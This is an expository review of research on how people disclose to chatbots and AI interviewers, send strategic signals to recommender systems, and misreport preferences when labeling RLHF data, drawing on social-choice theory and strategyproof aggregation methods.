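More admissions also don't necessarily mean more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar call the assumption that they do "mostly untested", though the few checks they found generally support it. In one study, answers about drug use matched biological tests better when people gave them on a computer than on paper. In another, reports of risky sex predicted infections better when people answered on a computer than to an interviewer. But Gnambs and Kaspar also cite work by Lelkes and colleagues (2012), in which anonymity led people to report more undesirable behaviour but made their reports less accurate. People may take less care over an answer when nobody can hold them accountable for it.

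### When the machine asks follow-up questions

Unlike a typical questionnaire, an assistant asks follow-up questions, expresses sympathy, and refers back to what the user said earlier. In these ways it resembles the human interviewer whose absence seems to have made people franker. Recent studies of AI interviewers are therefore more relevant to assistants, although few of them compare an AI with a person.

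In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained person, and told them which it was. They analysed 41 interviews about times when students had needed academic help, including times when they hadn't asked for it. The AI interviews produced about 65% more text, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and individual answers were, if anything, longer with the human interviewers. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. The AI apparently got more material by asking more questions, and there is little sign that students were more open with it. It ran on a small model, far weaker than current assistants, so a better AI interviewer might draw more out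 of students.

Only the students talking to the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all. They were asked more questions, but they may also have felt that ignoring a machine isn't rude. Without social pressure, it is easier to admit something awkward, but also to not answer at all.

Conversation can also reveal preferences without making people franker. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or text. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey. The study had no human interviewers, so it can't show whether people were more candid with the AI than with a person. But Wuttke and colleagues illustrate the use of follow-up questions with three imagined people who choose the same anti-immigration answer on a scale. One has struggled to find a flat and worries about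 housing. Another is fond of his immigrant colleagues and separates "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration. The third, when pressed, turns out to be repeating what her family thinks. None of them is hiding anything, but the scale doesn't record their reasons. An assistant could likewise learn more than a survey does by asking why.

Some people do say they prefer an AI interviewer on the telephone. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer on a sample of 104 members of an American survey panel. VKL Research, which built the system, employs three of the researchers. In the second of two rounds, 70 people picked up the phone and 30 completed the survey. A human interviewer later called back people who had answered at least one question and reached 24 of them. Six said they were more comfortable with the AI than with a person, and most were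 at least equally comfortable. In the first round, before the company improved the system, nobody had preferred the AI.

These figures probably overstate how comfortable people are. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself, so they never said how comfortable they were. The sample also excluded anyone who had already opted out of automated surveys. Comfort doesn't always lead to better answers. A few respondents tried to give the same answer to a series of questions without hearing them in full, and Leybzon and colleagues suspect people feel freer to do this when no person is listening.

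However, people can be surprisingly polite to an AI. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) analyzes the eight interviews that participants found least comfortable with each of several AI interviewers. Among these participants, those who disclosed little were especially uneasy about discussing subjects such as discrimination in detail. They often didn't tell the interviewer this, but reported the uncomfortable questions in a survey afterwards.

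A machine that converses well may bring back some of the pressure that people feel with a human interviewer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a finding by Rhim and colleagues that more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

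### The chatbot called Sam

In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot when it was introduced as a human. Each participant had two short conversations with chatbots, one of which the researchers introduced this way. Participants also thought they had disclosed more to that one, and found it more comforting. If people open up to machines because nobody is there, they should have been more guarded with the chatbot they were told was human.

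The details call for some caution. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study with only 22 participants. Both chatbots followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals, but one was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called "Sam". Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, and Laban concludes that the introduction itself made the difference, rather than a belief that Sam was human. Some participants may also have been playing along with what they thought the researchers wanted.

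The experiment counts against the claim that people always tell a machine more, but it doesn't test whether they answer honestly. The researchers measured disclosure by counting words, and people may write more to Sam simply because a curt reply to a person seems rude. Their answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, and they rated D12 as friendlier.

*Digital Confessions*, a larger experiment with 286 participants, found that people who disclosed to a chatbot and people who disclosed to a human rated their disclosures as equally intimate. Because participants rated their own disclosures, the ratings might not reflect a difference that a reader of the conversations would notice. Still, a sample of this size would probably have revealed an effect as large as the one Weisband and Kiesler found when a computer replaced an interviewer.

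The label also affects how close people feel to a chatbot. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in written exchanges designed to build friendship quickly. During the more personal exchanges, an AI's replies made people feel closer to their partner than real people's replies did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. The researchers attribute this effect mainly to how much the AI disclosed about itself. Closeness is not candour, but it is a common reason for confiding in someone, and in this study knowing that the partner was a machine reduced that closeness.

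A person might confide in a chatbot because it is impersonal and can't disapprove, or because it seems to understand. A blank web form has only the first advantage. A sympathetic assistant has some of both, but the more it seems like a person, the more its opinion may matter to the user. This may be why results are much more mixed for chatbots than for questionnaires.

### What people tell chatbots, and what they keep back

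Outside experiments, people share a lot of personal information with chatbots. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, examined conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models. Information that could identify somebody appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Other conversations included detailed sexual preferences and drug habits, which software that searches for names and phone numbers would miss.

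Some of these disclosures are incidental rather than frank. A person who pastes in a letter for translation passes on the names in it, including other people's, perhaps without thinking about them. WildChat's users had also agreed to let researchers collect their conversations in return for free access, so they may have cared less about privacy than most people. The analysis shows that users reveal sensitive things, but not what they left out.

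In more recent interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all the participants said that they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some had told one about grief or trauma, and one had described difficult experiences at work to ChatGPT in search of encouragement. Most took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations, though a few typed instead of speaking because they thought they were more likely to get absorbed and reveal something by accident when talking aloud. These people were responding to signs of understanding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people confide in machines mainly because nobody is there.

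Others deliberately hold back. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked students how to protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. Every student suggested leaving it out, and only three mentioned disguising it, for example by replacing a name with a placeholder. After taking part, all of them discussed ways to disguise details, such as removing them, replacing them with false ones or making them more general.

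An assistant can learn different things from each of these habits. A placeholder shows that something is missing. A general description, such as "a city in the north" for Leeds, is true but vague. A false detail looks exactly like a real one. If privacy advice spreads, assistants may receive more invented facts from careful people who would willingly tell the truth to someone they trusted.

The same person may be drawn to confide in a chatbot and also be wary of it. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) covers women who used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Participants felt that chatbots' interactivity and apparent intimacy led them to disclose more. But they also lacked confidence that existing privacy law would protect what they typed, and some avoided chatbots for personal or serious health problems because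 they doubted the answers. Some used separate accounts for work and private life because chatbots store conversation history, so an assistant would have only part of a woman's history in each account.

These women worried about who else might see the conversation, though they had little to fear from the chatbot's opinion of them. Gnambs and Kaspar similarly distinguish anonymity, which means nobody can link an answer to a person, from privacy, which concerns whether people who matter to the respondent will see it. In one study they cite, people thought computer and paper questionnaires were equally anonymous but expected more privacy on the computer. They also describe an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) in which people's answers depended on whether they believed a human was watching, not on whether one actually was.

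### Shame and the wish for a better answer

Even complete privacy would remove only some of the reasons for misreporting. In a typical survey about drugs, respondents get the same fee whether they tick "never" or "once", so their main reasons to lie are embarrassment and fear of exposure. Privacy removes those reasons, so it makes sense that a private screen brings out more admissions.

What people tell an assistant affects the answer they get, which sometimes makes them more honest. A man who drinks heavily and wants to know whether a painkiller is safe needs to tell the assistant about his drinking. He might play it down to his doctor, whose good opinion he values, but playing it down to the assistant would make its answer unreliable. The view that people are franker with machines is most convincing in cases like this, where they have less reason to feel ashamed and more to gain from telling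 the truth.

A layman who tells an assistant he is a doctor wants a more detailed answer. He isn't ashamed of being a layman, so he would make the same claim to a machine that had no opinions and kept no records. Similarly, the job applicants who stressed their analytical side to an AI assessor did so because they thought it would favour analytical people. Removing the fear of judgement doesn't remove the motive to get a better result. The questionnaire studies could hardly have detected this motive, because respondents weren't given replies that they could improve by misrepresenting themselves.

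A machine may even make this kind of pretence easier. The scruples and self-doubt that usually keep people from lying may be weaker with a chatbot, because lying to one may not feel like wronging anyone and little happens if the lie is not believed. This is a conjecture, but it fits with the skipped questions and careless survey answers, which also suggest that people feel less bound by manners when no person is listening.

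Both motives can operate in a single message. Suppose the heavy drinker writes, "I'm a nurse, and I get through a bottle of wine most nights. How much paracetamol can I take?" He is telling the truth about the wine, which he has never mentioned to his doctor, but he isn't a nurse. He said he was because he expected a layman to get a lecture. A developer who accepts or rejects the message as a whole will either record a job the man doesn't have or discard a true account of his drinking.

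## The view that users adjust their signals to help the system serve them

The heavy drinker who called himself a nurse wanted a full answer and chose his words to get one. People choose their clicks in a similar way when they use recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video on TikTok or the next song on Spotify. Many researchers who study these systems think such users are trying to explain themselves to a program that learns from crude signals. If so, designers who expect misleading clicks can still learn from them what people want.

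Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Engineers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as pressing "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as clicking or watching to the end, which people supposedly give without thinking about the algorithm. The interviewees often gave implicit feedback on purpose, especially to get more variety or more relevant posts. The paper's example is Ariela, a design student whose feed has become repetitive. She quickly skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping Douyin will offer her something else. An algorithm that treats the skip as dislike gets her taste wrong, but the skip does show that she has had enough of those videos for now.

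### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, offer a model of this behaviour. At each step t, the platform makes a recommendation Z_t, and the user responds with some behaviour B_t, such as watching, skipping or liking. The user's enjoyment is U(Z_t, B_t). A naive user considers only the current recommendation:

Naive: choose B_t to maximise U(Z_t, B_t)

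A strategic user also considers the recommendations that will follow. A simplified version of the model appears in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). There the user expects T recommendations in all and has a belief, A, about how the algorithm turns past behaviour into new recommendations:

Strategic: choose a way of behaving that maximises the expected total U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T), given A

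If T is 1, the two users behave identically. The belief A doesn't have to be correct, because people act on what they think the algorithm does. The 2023 version uses the long-run outcome instead of a total, and subtracts a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour.

Suppose an Instagram user comes across a cat video that she would enjoy, but believes that if she watches it, she will be shown only cat videos from then on. Say a cat video gives her 1 unit of enjoyment, a skipped video gives 0, and a typical video from a mixed feed gives 2. Over eleven recommendations, watching the first video yields 1 + 10 × 1, or 11 units, while skipping it yields 0 + 10 × 2, or 20, so she skips it. With the same taste in cat videos, she would watch it if she were about to close the app, because there would be no later recommendations to affect, and she would watch it without liking it if she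 believed that the algorithm counted only likes, which would give her 21 units.

Strategic behaviour can also benefit the platform. In a second example from the 2023 paper, a platform classes each viewer as liking horror, comedy or anything. One viewer likes eight of its ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform decides she likes anything and fills half her feed with comedies, so she enjoys 50% of what it shows her. If she ignores the two good comedies, the platform classes her as a horror fan and makes 99% of her feed horror, and she enjoys about 79% of it. The platform earns money from clicks, so it gains too. More generally, Cen and colleagues prove that if the platform and the user want exactly the same outcome, and the platform keeps its algorithm fixed, it does at least as well with a strategic user as with a naive one.

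The horror fan gives a false impression because the platform has no category for someone who mostly likes horror. Some of the people who claim to be doctors may have the same problem. If an assistant in effect has one style for laymen and another for professionals, a well-read layman has to pick whichever comes closer to what he needs.

### The music-player experiment

To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random whatever participants did, so the groups heard the same mix of music and differed only in what the researchers had told them.

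The researchers told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group got no information about the algorithm.

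Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. Compared with people who got no information, the first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes and the second gave 3.0 fewer, after adjustment for behaviour in the first session.

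The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to show the algorithm more of their reactions.

Participants may have just been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Telling people that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the promise of recommendations didn't suggest any particular behaviour, yet it changed several, including clicks on the pause and back buttons, which the instructions never mentioned. Second, people who heard that listening time mattered cut back on likes, though nobody had mentioned likes to them. Third, younger and older participants responded to the promise differently,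 with the younger ones relying more on quick skips.

The second reason is the most persuasive, since it is hard to see why a wish to please would make people use the like button less. The third is weak because younger and older people might also differ in how they try to please a researcher, and because only the age difference in quick skips was statistically significant among the age differences in response to the promise.

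Information about the algorithm mattered about as much to people who expected no recommendations as to people who expected them, which fits the model badly. A strategic user cares how the algorithm works because it will choose what she gets later, so the information should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations. Those who expected none may have been following habits from Spotify, where likes do affect what they hear. They may also have been willing to help a system learn even when they had nothing to gain.

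In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that kind of willingness in people playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The study included five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI to make proposals changed those choices to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from its training. They kept up the changed behaviour when they played again knowing that they were no longer training anything, so strategic habits can outlast the situation that produced them.

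### What people say they do on real platforms

After the music experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree.

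One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up during the experiment because they love the band and punk music in general. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," they explained. The thumbs-up misstated their opinion of the song but accurately indicated the kind of music they wanted. Other participants let a playlist in one genre run for a day or two to attract similar songs, or clicked away quickly from posts so that the algorithm wouldn't treat them as interested.

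### Why a cooperative user should teach

There is also a mathematical argument that people should behave like this. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, assuming they do it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this assumption can fail when people know a machine is learning from them. For example, making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to show a robot where to find the spare beans.

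"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Because the robot's mistakes lower the reward for both, the human has good reason to teach and the robot to learn.

In their example, the two make paperclips and staples. The human's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

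θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the human likes both about equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, so the human gains 4.1 from the robot's items after giving up 0.02 on their own.

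If the human makes two staples, the total reward is 92 × (1 − θ). If the human makes one of each, it is always 51. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, about 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A human with θ at 0.49 thus gets better help by slightly misleading the robot. This works even though the robot in this calculation assumes that the human is simply making what they like best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act in ways that teach the system quickly, even if their immediate results are somewhat worse.

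A robot can do even better if it knows that the human is teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the human taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the human received a higher reward.

### Two ways to misread a user

Real systems don't know which users are teaching them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is worse when it is wrong.

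They illustrate the difference with a robot that watches someone walk to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, then sees the person on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic rules it out, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person wasn't teaching, that certainty is unjustified, since they might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed.

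Milli and Dragan prove that a related ranking holds in every game where the human and the robot share a reward. Write U(human, robot) for the reward that a pair achieves, with L for literal and P for pedagogic. Then:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so U(P, P) is at least U(P, L). The pedagogic human has adapted to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal human would, so U(P, L) is at least U(L, L). And the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so U(L, L) is at least U(L, P). A robot that treats ordinary behaviour as a lesson therefore never does better than one that takes a lesson at face value.

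They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The robots had to infer from each person's route which colours were safe. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would study their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. The pedagogic robot did worse when paired with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did when paired with people who were teaching, as the proof implies. More surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach.

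One reason is that people were inconsistent teachers. The model of a teacher was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who had a learner to teach. In simulations with that mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one.

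A more accurate model of people may not fix the problem either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring preferences. It might do very well at predicting actions that only one kind of person takes, which already reveal the preference, but badly on ambiguous actions, where the robot's inference depends more on the model. This is a serious problem for the hopeful view of strategic signals, because even when people are trying to communicate, a system that interprets their behaviour as strategic can infer their preferences less accurately than one that takes it at face value.

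### When the algorithm changes

Strategic clicks also become misleading once the platform changes its algorithm. Suppose the horror fan's platform decides to show less toxic content, and many of the horror films she likes count as toxic. The platform expects to lose clicks because, in its data, she never clicks on comedies. But she might start clicking on the comedies she had been ignoring, to steer her feed toward them instead. Cen and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that a platform can correctly predict its results under the current algorithm and still expect a loss from a change that would bring a gain. The prediction can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one. Naive users don't cause this problem, because they react to a film the same way whichever algorithm recommended it.

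A richer set of categories can make matters worse. Suppose the platform adds a category that closely matches the horror fan's pretended taste but shows her a feed she dislikes. Her old pretence no longer works, so she may switch to a different one that gets the platform fewer clicks.

Assistants change often, so their developers face the same difficulty. Suppose a company replaces the flattering model, which led writers to disown their drafts, with one that is frank with everybody. The old conversations would still suggest that authors want gentler criticism than reviewers do, even if the old model's flattery produced that difference. Some writers may also keep disowning their drafts out of habit, as the people in the ultimatum game kept up their changed behaviour.

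Systems can also learn from short-lived behaviour that users never meant as a signal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, and this had the unintended effects of lastingly changing people's feeds and making the platform more engaging.

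### Wrong theories and other motives

To interpret a strategic signal, a developer has to know what the user believes about the algorithm, and those beliefs are often wrong. Li and colleagues note that people understand very little about how platforms work and rely on "folk theories", informal explanations they put together from experience. The participants in the music experiment tried to train an algorithm that was playing songs at random during the sessions. Cen and colleagues assume in their 2023 model that users know the algorithm perfectly, which they admit is a strong assumption. They expect wrong beliefs to make the problems worse.

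People may also plan less than they do in the model. In a follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants money at once and could have taught the AI to do the same later. They rejected the offers anyway, which suggests they were following their intuitions about fairness. A developer who assumed they were calculating their long-term gain would misinterpret those rejections.

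Some users don't want the system to understand them. One participant in the survey by Cen and colleagues clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, clicks "dislike" on ones they enjoy, and leaves videos playing in an empty room, to be "purposefully unpredictable". Others search for embarrassing things only in a private browsing window. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who ignore recommendations so that their tastes won't drift. If such people exist, they skip some content because they fear they would come to like it.

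Users may also adjust their signals to influence what other people see. In a survey reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of 100 people said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, for this reason. On TikTok, readers have organised to boost books by marginalised authors. When Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, it significantly improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and barely affected the system's overall accuracy. The campaigners were being helpful, but an algorithm that treated their clicks as evidence of their own reading tastes would misjudge them. Such signals work more like votes, and users who disagree can use them against each other.

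### From likes to sentences

Cen and colleagues think platforms should remove the reasons for strategic behaviour. They call a platform trustworthy if users can't do better than behaving naively and if doing so gives them at least a minimum benefit. The second condition matters because a platform that showed only videos everybody hates would also give people no reason to strategize. They suggest letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them better ways to provide feedback.

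An AI assistant seems to offer the second of these. An Instagram viewer can't show by skipping a video that she likes cats but that one cat video a day is enough, whereas a ChatGPT user can type exactly that. This should remove much of the need for indirect signals, but Goedecke pretended only after asking plainly for criticism and getting too little. Developers can learn from such pretending which honest requests their assistant fails to meet, or which ones users expect it to fail to meet.

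Skipping a video one would enjoy may mislead an algorithm, but it isn't a false statement. A layman who tells an assistant "I'm a doctor" is also making a false claim, which the assistant may use in ways he never considered, such as leaving out the advice to see a doctor. He could instead ask for an answer written as if for a doctor, which conveys the same wish honestly. The Blink-182 fan had no such option, because he couldn't use the thumbs-up button to show that he liked a song but not its genre.

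Users also give up less when they pretend in words than when they pretend through their choices. The Instagram user gives up a video she would have enjoyed, and the human in the staples game gives up 0.02. Someone who types a false job title gives up nothing, except perhaps some comfort if he dislikes lying, so more people may do it, and for smaller gains. Because the assistant replies quickly, he may also learn what works sooner than he would with a feed, though he gets no such feedback on what the assistant stores for later.

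The ranking that Milli and Dragan prove applies to sentences as well as actions, as long as its assumptions hold. When an assistant can't tell who is adjusting their story, it ranks higher if it takes people at their word. If a real doctor mentions her job and the assistant treats this only as a request for detail, it ignores a useful fact. But the proof assumes that the user and the assistant want the same outcome, which is doubtful if someone claims a profession to get information that the company means to restrict. It also assumes that a strategic user does at least as well as a plain-spoken one when the assistant believes him. That assumption fails for the heavy drinker if an answer written for nurses leaves out a warning he needed.

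## The view that feedback is like a vote, which people may have reason to misreport

Someone who steers her own TikTok feed doesn't have to compete with other people's preferences. But when many people's feedback trains one AI model, they all have to live with the result, and each may try to pull it towards what they want. Economists who work on mechanism design have long studied this problem in elections and auctions, and some researchers now apply their methods to RLHF, treating a rating as a kind of vote. People vote with the outcome in mind, so developers who read ratings as sincere descriptions of taste may misjudge what people prefer.

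### Three labelers and one level of bluntness

Suppose a company asks three labelers how blunt its assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 4 and 9, and each is happier the closer the assistant is to their own number. The company could use the average of their reports or the median, which is the middle report.

| Reports | Who misreports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | Nobody | 5 | 4 |
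| 2, 4, 10 | The labeler who wants 9 | 5.33 | 4 |
| 0, 4, 9 | The labeler who wants 2 | 4.33 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 9 | The labeler who wants 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each of these misreports moves the average closer to what the misreporter wants, but none of them helps if the median is used instead. For example, the labeler who wants 9 could move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would take it further from 9.

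If the company uses the average, and the labelers know each other's wishes and keep adjusting their reports, the reports settle at 0, 2 and 10. The average is then 4, the same as the median of what they actually want, so the assistant turns out reasonably well. But every report is false, and a company that used them to personalise the assistant would misjudge what all three people want.

Labelers in RLHF can exaggerate their preferences, even though they usually choose between two responses instead of naming a number. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a mild preference for blunt responses might pick the blunt one in only 60% of similar pairs. If he picks it every time, he looks like someone with a much stronger preference. Exaggerating is even easier with numerical ratings. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example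 of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards his real opinion.

### The voting rule inside RLHF

Developers who train a reward model on many people's choices are using a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard RLHF implicitly follows the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it.

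Suppose labelers compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can assign any reward to each response. Training adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A response with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The Borda score gives a response one point for each win, so it is the average win rate on a different scale. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

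A voter can exploit the Borda count by ranking a strong rival to his favorite below options he likes even less. Suppose five labelers compare a gentle response, a blunt one and an irrelevant one. Three like the gentle response best, two prefer the blunt one, and all five like the irrelevant one least. If they are honest, the gentle response wins 60% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of its comparisons with the irrelevant one, an average of 80%. The blunt response averages 70%, so the gentle one gets the higher reward.

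Suppose the two labelers who like bluntness claim to prefer the irrelevant response to the gentle one. The gentle response's average win rate falls to 60%, while the blunt one's stays at 70%. The blunt response's best-fitting reward is then about 0.3 higher than the gentle one's, although three of the five labelers still choose the gentle response in direct comparisons. The false votes also raise the reward of the irrelevant response, which none of the labelers want.

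The two labelers would need to know which response is the main rival and be shown the right pairs. A company that checks its labelers' work might also notice that they chose irrelevant answers and dismiss them for carelessness. An exaggerated preference between two decent responses would be much harder to spot.

### What one strategic labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out how such behaviour can affect a trained model. In their setting, each of k labelers compares a fixed set of responses. A labeler's reward is a weighted sum of each response's known features, with weights that differ from person to person. An honest labeler follows the Bradley-Terry formula using his real weights, while a strategic one, who cares only about how well the finished model suits him, chooses as if he had other weights. The company wants the highest average reward across all the labelers.

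In one of their examples, responses have two features, which could be detail and warmth. One labeler cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, the company picks A, because its total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75. But the labeler who likes detail can pretend to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail. This cancels out the other labeler's preference for warmth, so the company picks B. The detail labeler's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeler's falls from 0.5 to 0.

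Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can manipulate two existing methods designed for people with different preferences. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to maximise the worst-off labeler's reward. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the results of Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad.

In the proof, this labeler strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including him. For example, if the responses he likes happen to use numbered headings, he can pull the model towards those responses by pretending to care strongly about numbered headings. Kleine Buening and colleagues built this case to be as damaging as possible, so it doesn't show how often a real labeler could do the same.

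### Why guaranteed honesty is costly

A company might respond by looking for a strategyproof method, under which honesty is always a labeler's best choice whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such a method can lead to much worse results. Their proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The version they use applies when voters may rank the options in any order. A strategyproof voting rule must then either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

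The proof treats RLHF as an election, with responses as candidates and labelers as voters. If no labeler can gain by misreporting to the training method, no voter can gain by misreporting in the corresponding election, so the theorem applies. Such a method must therefore either follow one labeler's preferences, which serves the others badly when their tastes are opposed to that labeler's, or consider only two responses, which serves everyone badly when both are poor.

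In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten labelers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss would remain even if the company knew everyone's reported preferences perfectly. Many groups would do much better than this worst case. For example, if all ten labelers wanted the same thing, following one labeler's preferences would suit everyone.

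The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the bluntness example because the example limits how labelers can rank the results. Each labeler prefers results closer to his own number, which economists call having single-peaked preferences. A labeler who liked both very gentle and very blunt criticism, but hated anything in between, would break this assumption.

### A median with many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to responses with many features, using a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable.) The developers first use each labeler's choices to estimate his weights and a range of other plausible weights. They then find the median weight for each feature across labelers, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights. Finally, they score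 each possible version of the assistant by the worst result that any of these medians gives it, and choose the version with the best score.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. Apart from constants and slowly growing terms, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is:

κ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave parts of the assistant's possible behaviour untested. Collecting four times as many comparisons of the same kind halves the possible gain.

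If labelers are honest, the model's shortfall from the best average reward is at most roughly:

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

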